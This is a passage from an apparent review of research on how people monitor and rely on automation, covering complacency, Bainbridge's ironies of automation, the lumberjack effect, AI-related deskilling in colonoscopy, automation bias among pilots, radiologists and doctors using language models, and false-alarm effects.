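| 100 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $2.00 |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | $0.20 |

With the better pump, the ideal operator takes ten times as long to notice a failure. An investigator who saw only the five-hour delay might call her complacent, but checking every hour would cost about five times as much as her schedule does. Checking only once a day would fall below the standard, but it would cost just eight cents an hour more than the ideal. An operator could do this for years before anyone noticed the difference.

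The example leaves out much of real monitoring. In an experiment with six dials, how likely people were to look at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed, and they did not check each dial at regular intervals. Responding to those cues is sensible if they show that trouble is near, and an optimal schedule would have to allow for them. It would also need a measure of how serious each missed failure is, and in aviation or medicine people may disagree widely about that.

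*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out an optimal strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, then compares it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, as the idea of complacency predicts. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so. The best strategy depends on the automation's reliability in the pump example but not in this model, so whether operators are judged complacent may depend on which losses the researcher includes.

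Researchers can answer part of the objection by recording where people look instead of inferring it from what they miss. This avoids the circular argument that an operator missed the failure because she was complacent and must have been complacent because she missed it. But eye tracking does not establish how often an operator should check a gauge. An operator who looks at a gauge less often when it is automated may be doing what the automation was meant to allow.

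In the 1993 experiment, participants using automation whose reliability kept changing caught 82% of its failures while doing the same three tasks, so a rate far above 33% was possible. If they did the other tasks equally well, the participants using steady automation could have monitored it more without doing worse on those tasks. Steady automation may still have needed less checking than changing automation, but it missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so overlooking most of its failures was hardly justified.

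### Is complacency a folk concept?

A more basic objection is that complacency explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea about the mind that researchers treat as science. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the first into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations they were meant for.

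Accident investigations support this criticism. Aerossurance describes past definitions that relate complacency to boredom, overconfidence, contentment and trust, and notes that one widely used accident classification system lists the term without defining it. When the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined incidents involving track workers since 2005, it classified 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In a 2015 near miss, a team assumed they could walk back along an open railway line after lunch because they had done so safely that morning. Nobody in that case was supervising automation. Saying that the team judged the risk by its earlier luck describes the error better than calling the team complacent.

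Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that concepts of this kind can be measured through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, are distinct from performance, and can be proved wrong. They cited a large body of experiments. But they were defending situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening), mental workload and trust in automation, so complacency needs a separate defence.

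Experiments can test the idea of complacency, at least in the narrow sense, because it predicts that automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Thackray and Touchstone largely did not find this effect. The later finding that competing tasks matter made the prediction more specific. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* builds on this by explaining complacency through attention and linking it to the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice.

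This defence is also partly consistent with the critics' position. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended studying characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind, and detection rates and eye-movement records measure performance. The word does more harm in accident reports, where investigators usually have no such measurements and readers may take it as a judgement of someone's character.

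The argument continued in 2014, when De Winter proposed that researchers treat concepts such as situation awareness simply as names for what their tests measure. Critics answered that the terms are still used outside the laboratory, where investigations and court cases now accuse practitioners of "losing situation awareness". In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to the wider habit of treating people as components of a work system, which they trace to an analogy with physical machines. On this view, the mistake on the Royal Majesty began before the voyage, when someone assumed that an officer could be a dependable backup for a navigation system that almost never failed.

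### Are some people more complacent than others?

In 1993, researchers introduced a questionnaire to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. One of its 16 statements was about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Most concerned trust in particular machines, some of which, such as video recorders, have since fallen out of use.

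*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new statements on 475 online respondents. The statements formed two scales, one about using automation to ease a heavy workload and the other about monitoring the automation. Respondents also read imaginary situations and said how often they would check the automation in each.

Only the monitoring scale was significantly related to these answers. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. It also predicted the answers better than the old questionnaire and general trust in machines did, which fits the idea that complacency depends more on where people direct their attention than on how much they trust the machine. But people who say that monitoring matters will naturally also say that they would do it, and the study didn't have anyone watch a gauge while doing another task.

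Differences between people are probably only a small part of the problem, so using such a questionnaire to choose monitors would probably help only a little. The 2010 review found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not remove it, although practice that includes deliberate automation failures may do more. In the 1993 experiment, whose participants were not selected for vigilance, changing the automation's reliability or removing the other tasks had a large effect on whether people caught its failures.

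## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

An operator who notices that automation has failed still has to work out what is wrong and take over, often at short notice. Many researchers think people get worse at this as automation does more of the work. Others doubt that the laboratory evidence for this applies to real control rooms.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the classic argument that automation makes the remaining human work harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers ran the process and people stood by for trouble. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

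1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, along with the jobs of monitoring the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so she needs unusual actions, more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.
3. Manual skill fades without practice. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, but one who has only been monitoring may make it swing back and forth around the target. She then cannot easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings.
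4. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also need to act and see the results to acquire it in the first place.
5. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time.

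Automation leaves people the rare and difficult cases while removing the practice and current knowledge they need to handle them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller may keep the level normal by pumping in more liquid, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the pump can no longer keep up.

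Bainbridge's argument applies only where a person has to take over. She recommended automatic shutdown for plants that can stop cheaply and simply, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. She also compared people who control a process with people who watch one, so her argument does not establish that each further step of automation makes failures harder to handle. Testing that requires a way to rank systems by how automated they are.

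### Stages and degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the usual scheme in 2000. It divides automation into four stages, which software for the airport security officer could cover as follows:

- **Gathering information:** the software sharpens the X-ray image.
- **Analysing it:** the software marks a shape as a probable explosive.
- **Choosing an action:** the software recommends a second search.
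- **Carrying it out:** the software diverts the bag to the search area.

Each stage can be automated to a different level. When choosing an action, for example, the software might list options, recommend one, or go ahead unless the officer vetoes it. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or automates a stage to a higher level. This ranking is only rough, and doesn't determine whether a system that analyses everything but recommends nothing is more or less automated than one that analyses little but recommends actions.

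People who no longer take an active part in a task may be slow or unable to step in when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud and colleagues follow Endsley and Kiris (1995) in defining it as a loss of situation awareness, which here includes both understanding what is happening and anticipating what comes next.

Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with a computer program that took over varying amounts of the decision-making. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Full automation did more harm than intermediate levels, which Endsley and Kiris blamed mainly on the change from working on a problem to passively watching a solution. Passive watching also seems to affect professionals. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts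 in recorded traffic that they only monitored.

### The lumberjack effect

The idea that more automation helps in normal operation but makes failures worse has the nickname "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a meta-analysis from 2014 in which they had tested it on 18 experiments. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

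For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
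| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the costs. Performance after a breakdown fell with more automation in only five of the nine experiments. The result for situation awareness barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, and the result for workload just missed it. The method also treated any non-significant difference as a tie, so an experiment too small to detect an effect counted as showing none.

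Automation's drawbacks appeared to grow sharply when it went from supporting analysis to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay aware of the situation, much as they remember words better if they have produced them themselves. But this comparison came from a search for patterns after the main analysis, and only two of its six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. A sharp change at this boundary is therefore plausible but needs more tests.

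Even if the trade-off is real, less automation is not always better. Suppose people using a modest aid make mistakes in 4% of routine cases and mishandle 20% of the aid's failures. With a more automated version, they make mistakes in only 1% of routine cases but mishandle 60% of failures. If both versions fail equally often and all mistakes are equally serious, the more automated one is better as long as it fails in less than about 7% of cases. If mishandling a failure is 100 times as serious as a routine mistake, it is better only if it fails in fewer than about one in 1,300 cases.

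### A test in a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks, but *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) studied licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation made no detectable difference to their workload or to how well they handled the failure.

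Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve was part of the plant and the computer support itself never failed. Support that works well might help a crew deal with a broken valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support gives wrong instructions or stops. This is a serious objection, but the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure, so the crews had to solve a problem the automation could not, much as Bainbridge described.

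The reply also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. But the 2014 meta-analysis had used loose measures too. It treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, although people can follow wrong advice for other reasons.

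Wickens and colleagues made three further objections:

- Only eight crews took part. In a comparison of two conditions, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. However, a later analysis that added two more scenarios also found no significant effect on response time or task performance.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.
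- The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. These ratings deserve some weight, but they might also reflect unfamiliarity with the new system.

The nuclear study therefore gives some reason to doubt that more automation always reduces awareness, but it provides little evidence about failures of the automation itself. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., has a similar limitation. More automation reduced perceived workload in their complex control task during both normal and disrupted operation, but a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

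Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, and that laboratory data therefore cannot reliably predict how people will perform in complex systems. If so, results from one nuclear simulator may not apply to an aircraft cockpit either.

A better test would give professional crews aids that analyze information and aids that choose actions, then make the aid fail without warning. It would measure routine performance, performance after the failure, and what the crews knew about the plant just before the failure. If the lumberjack effect holds, crews with more automation would do better until the failure and worse after it.

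Such a test would need many crews because each crew can experience a first failure only once, so different crews would have to use different aids. Researchers would need about 64 crews per aid for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Few organisations could spare that many, so researchers would probably have to combine results from several simulators.

### When two kinds of automation work together

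A single system may provide several degrees of automation at once. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested such a combination with 192 people in a simulated air traffic control task. The lower-degree automation highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict or a near miss, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. The higher-degree automation resolved conflicts for them. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) describes similar aids, in which the higher-degree aid directed one aircraft in a pair to climb 1,000 feet.

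Each participant experienced a single automation failure. The table compares how many people missed it with the group that had only the higher-degree automation.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Higher only | Higher | Baseline |
| Both | Higher only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Lower only | Lower | 42 points higher |

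Reliable highlighting helped people catch failures of the higher-degree automation, and they caught them 23.6 seconds sooner on average. But when the highlighting also failed, people did worse than they would have without it. Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

The last row fits poorly with a simple version of the lumberjack effect, because people missed the failure of the less automated system far more often. An aid that only directs attention can evidently leave people unaware of whatever it omits. However, the lumberjack effect also covers how well people perform after they notice a failure, which these miss rates do not measure.

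Whether to provide both aids depends on how often they fail together. Based on the figures in the table, adding the highlighting reduces missed failures of the higher-degree automation unless the highlighting also fails in more than about 35% of the cases where that automation fails. Two aids that use the same faulty radar data could easily fail together more often than that.

### Losing track and losing skill

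Experiments lasting an hour or two can show that people lose track of a situation, but not that they lose skill. An operator who has lost track may recover within minutes if she has time to study the displays, whereas one whose skill has faded may respond badly even when she knows what is happening. Researchers could separate the two by giving operators enough time to catch up before they take over. If these operators still performed worse than others who had kept practising, that would point to lost skill.

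The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

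The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of almost 28 years.

In a US survey reported by Scientific American in 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. It notes that a trend over time, seasonal variation or a change in patients could also explain the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained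 after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out other causes because they had no comparison group of centres without AI.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. They were still using AI on other days, and may have become used to letting it direct their attention. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software. If these doctors kept this habit on days without AI, they would find fewer adenomas, but they could perhaps correct it quickly.

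### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
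| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

Two other differences could explain the results. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to be affected. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, while the decline in Poland may have mostly involved less dangerous growths, since the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, hardly changed there. The Norwegian results are also too imprecise to rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

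Bainbridge also worried that although former manual operators could draw on skills they had learned before automation, their successors might never acquire them. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss, but by the third phase they had on average 17 more months of practice than in the first. Practice might be expected to improve their results, so the lack of change after adjustment for differences between patients could hide some learning that AI had displaced. The study found no significant effect of time on detection, however, which makes this less likely. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, the opposite of what Bainbridge feared. But they studied only six doctors, so one or two unusually able trainees could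 account for the result.

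## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

An automated aid can do harm even when its users have kept their skills and know what is going on, because they may accept its wrong advice. One reason is automation bias, a term the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in the 1990s for using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

Someone who copies an answer without checking it shows automation bias whether the answer is right or wrong. But experiments can usually detect the bias only through omission and commission errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, counts acting on wrong advice as a commission error only if other available information could have exposed the mistake.

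### Three proposed causes

Dzindolet and colleagues set out the three explanations that Mosier and Skitka offered in 1996.

One possible explanation is that people want to save effort. They often take a mental shortcut instead of working through the evidence, and a ready-made answer is a convenient one. If this is the cause, people should search less once they have the machine's answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy found this in 1994, when many pilots who received a poor route from an automated planner explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. People should also defer more when checking is laborious, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do. People should defer less if they have to decide before they see the machine's answer.

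Another explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority. If so, they would make more errors the more reliable they believe it to be. They would also follow it even when they can see evidence that contradicts it, because they would give that evidence less weight.

The remaining explanation is that people share responsibility with the machine. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) notes that they even clap and cheer less loudly. If so, people who regard the machine as a teammate would probably neglect the parts of the job it covers, but less so if they felt personally responsible for the result.

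All three explanations could be true at once. None of them explains why people also ignore good advice, so they can explain at most part of how people use automated aids.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did the same work without one. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simple flight simulation. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint.

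Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, silent on six and wrong on six. Skitka's NASA report gives the averages from which this table follows. (The figure of about 6 in the last column is what the other averages imply.)

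| Events | Handled correctly with aid | Handled correctly without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, and those without it missed 3% of the same events. They also obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none of them, and 23% obeyed all six. (One passage of the report says that aided students were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but its own average gives 59%.)

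Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid did better than those without it. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. The paper's abstract reports that unaided students outperformed aided ones, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

### A fire message with no fire

Students with ten minutes of practice might be unusually easy to mislead, so in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine-monitoring system falsely reported a fire.

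The pilots had heard beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it. Sarter and Woods found similar inert knowledge in the pilots they tested.

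This result does not show what the pilots would have done without the automated message. In a separate study by other researchers, described in Aviation Today, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used a paper checklist.

### Effort, authority or shared responsibility?

The students considered the aid fairly unreliable. They estimated that it announced 81% of the events it should have, although the actual figure was 94%. All of them also correctly recalled that the instruments were perfectly accurate. Authority alone does not easily explain why they followed the aid instead.

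Still, students who thought the aid made more mistakes obeyed fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44). This fits the authority explanation, but cause and effect may run the other way. A student who never compares the aid with the gauges will not discover its mistakes and so will rate it more highly.

Shared responsibility had the strongest statistical link with errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. This result comes from only 39 students, who answered after the task, when some may have been trying to explain how they had worked.

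*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But deliberately holding some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

In a further experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in pairs. If sharing responsibility causes the errors, having a partner might increase them, but a partner should also catch some of them. Error rates did not differ significantly between individuals and pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The two effects may have cancelled out, and the co-pilots also had little chance to watch the gauges because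 they were working through 75 multiplication problems.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice to save effort. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as students without it did, and reported trying just as hard. Any attention they saved on the gauges did not make them better at tracking the target with the joystick.

### Did they look at the contradicting evidence?

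A person who obeys a wrong instruction may not have checked it, or may have checked it and discounted the result. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by removing the need to check. Seventy students imagined flying a damaged twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Before choosing which engine to shut down, students had to state correctly which one each source indicated they should shut down. They then made 18 choices, each with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

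The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. They showed no general preference for the machine when both sources were in plain view, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulation had probably obeyed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges.

In two other versions, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, students again had no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated that action was needed. In the reactor version, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Some students acted even when the source indicating action was the less reliable one. In the flight simulation, the aid's wrong instructions were generally to take an action when the gauges indicated none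 or a different one. Some of the errors there may therefore reflect a preference for acting over doing nothing, and the same could be true of the pilots' response to the false fire.

Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of their explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people allocate attention. Their model works roughly like this:

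1. The reliability of the automation, the person's attitudes and experience, and the demands of the situation together make the person more or less inclined to check.
2. A person who is less inclined to check gives less attention to information that could contradict the automation.
3. While the automation works, this does no visible harm, so the person has even less reason to check next time. A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect.
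4. When the automation fails, the person makes an omission error if it stayed silent and a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

This explanation fits well with the flight simulation, where the joystick needed constant attention, and with the monitoring experiments in which competing tasks led people to miss failures. It also explains why the same students made both kinds of error.

Cases where people looked at the evidence and still followed the aid are harder to explain by inattention. The inattention model can account for many of them, because a person may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. But if every error made while looking counts as inattentive looking, no eye-tracking record could contradict the model. A fair test needs evidence that people took in the contradiction. Skitka's scenarios provide it, because students had to report what both sources recommended. Some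 of them then followed the less reliable source because it called for action. Inattention cannot explain those choices, although the students made them in imaginary situations without time pressure.

Inattention also does not easily explain why the Volvo drivers who saw the obstacle waited for the car to brake. It probably explains most errors when people are busy, but fewer when the evidence is in plain view. Writing about computer support in health care, Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that several mechanisms produce errors that people describe as over-reliance, and that training or new procedures will not address all of them.

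### Radiologists and wrong ratings

A radiologist has to look at a mammogram to rate it, so she can't skip the evidence as a busy pilot can skip a gauge. In a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system and used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

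| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong | Correct overall (40 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two. More experienced readers did hardly any better when the rating was right and much better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the images with a wrong rating.

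A radiologist who had copied every AI rating would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ratings. They were therefore bad at telling correct ratings from wrong ones, and trusting the AI less would not have fixed that.

The experiment compares images that had right ratings with images that had wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without any advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure diagnostic accuracy without AI, and found that wrong AI advice lowered it significantly. Correct advice reportedly raised the probability of a right decision tenfold, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

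Another difference is that rating a mammogram, unlike reading a gauge, is a matter of judgement. A radiologist who is unsure about an ambiguous shadow may therefore accept a wrong suggestion without ignoring any evidence. The imaginary system also got 30% of its later ratings wrong, far more than a hospital would want, so the results show how radiologists respond to wrong advice but not how often they would receive it.

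### Wrong advice from language models

Earlier aids gave a short message or a rating, whereas a language model gives a diagnosis with reasons, in fluent and confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested the idea directly. Explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong recommendations, and the review of medical education reports that they sometimes increase users' trust in them.

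A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained in AI still follow its wrong advice. Participants needed at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model, including hands-on practice (FindATrial, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations with doctors who received only error-free ones. All were free to ignore the advice, which came from ChatGPT-4o (AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*). The trial enrolled 44 doctors, and reviewers scored their answers without knowing which group each doctor was in (Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*).

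The doctors who received wrong recommendations diagnosed less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without AI advice, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of help from correct ones, as in the mammogram experiment.

The content of training may matter more than its length. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Telling students that they must check did not significantly reduce this number. Teaching them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them reduced it to 2.59, or about 43% of the wrong instructions, but did not reduce omission errors.

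*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use written cases. The study instead had an AI make suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. It too found a sign of over-reliance. Such early advice could do more harm than advice on a finished case, because it can influence which questions the doctor asks and therefore what evidence she obtains. But she can also test a doubtful suggestion by asking the patient another question.

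### Is it irrational to follow a machine that is usually right?

Someone who cannot tell which pieces of advice are wrong may do best to follow all of them, as was true of the airport security officer with her 95% reliable software. But most people can check advice to some extent, so the question is how accurate the check must be to be worth acting on.

Suppose that a doctor has to answer yes or no in 1,000 cases. An aid is right in 95% of them, and she is right in 80% on her own. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 230 cases. The aid will be right in 190 of these and the doctor in 40. In another ten cases, both will be wrong. The odds that the aid is right when they disagree are:

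(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

When she disagrees with the aid, she should overrule it only if a second look gives her evidence that is more than 4.75 times as likely if she is right as if the aid is right. A second look that finds the right answer 80% of the time is not enough, because its evidence is only 4 times as likely, but one that finds it 90% of the time gives a ratio of 9, which is enough if it supports her answer.

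| Doctor's policy | Errors where aid is right | Errors where aid is wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Always follow the aid | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Take a second look that is 80% accurate | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| Take a second look that is 90% accurate | 19 | 14 | 33 |

With the weaker second look, she makes far fewer commission errors than if she always followed the aid, but more errors in total. An experimenter who counted only the cases where the aid was wrong would conclude that she had improved. The stronger second look also reduces the total, so following the aid without looking is then a mistake.

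By this standard, the students in the flight simulation had little excuse for following wrong instructions. The gauges were always right, and the aid had just indicated where to look, so one glance would have been a nearly perfect check. They averaged 88.7 correct responses, almost exactly what they would have scored by following the aid without checking. Missing the events it did not announce is more forgivable, because catching those would have required watching the gauges constantly while using the joystick.

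The pilots judged afterwards that they were not justified in acting on a single message, even though leaving a burning engine running could be much worse than shutting down a healthy one. They also had other indicators to consult. The argument that following the machine was rational is strongest for the less experienced radiologists, who would have scored higher by copying the AI every time.

The calculation also assumes that the aid's reliability stays the same. If it fell to 75%, always following the aid would produce 250 errors, more than the doctor would make alone, and she would have no way of noticing. If she worked out her own answer first in a random tenth of the cases, she could notice the drop, because her answer would differ from the aid's in about 35 of every 100 of those cases instead of 23.

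## Do false alarms and missed events harm performance in different ways?

Two warning systems can have the same overall reliability of 90% even if all of one system's errors are false alarms and all of the other's are missed events. Users have reason to treat the two systems in opposite ways, so the systems may do different kinds of harm.

### Acting on alarms and accepting silence

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance in the narrower sense (staying passive during silence) in papers published in 2001 and 2004. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm less believable, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less believable. If the two responses are independent, false alarms should not affect reliance and misses should not affect compliance. An ideal user would behave this way. If a smoke detector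 goes off whenever its owner makes toast but has never missed a fire, the owner has good reason to doubt the alarm but no reason to check the house for smoke while the detector is quiet.

The two kinds of error should also harm different tasks. A person who complies less with alarms will respond late to real ones or ignore them, while a person who relies less on silence will keep checking for missed events and do worse at other work.

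### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose that the airport security officer's software detects 95% of explosives and gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless bags. That is a d′ of about 3.3, which is very good. Suppose also that 1% of bags hold explosives, far more than at any real airport. Among 10,000 bags, the results would be:

| Software | Explosives | Harmless | Share of verdicts that are right |
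|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Silent | 5 | 9,405 | 99.95% |

Researchers call the 16% the positive predictive value and the 99.95% the negative predictive value. The positive value is low because harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the harmless bags is many more bags than 95% of the dangerous ones. If only one bag in 1,000 held explosives, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true at the 1% rate, the software would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% without missing any more explosives.

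Explosives are 16 times as likely after an alarm as before it, even with five false alarms for every true one. An officer who gets that many false alarms may nevertheless conclude that the software is poor.

### Crying wolf

People who get many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews several experiments on this effect. In one, by Bliss and colleagues (1995), just under 10% of participants ignored every alarm when 25% of the alarms were true and answered every alarm when 75% were.

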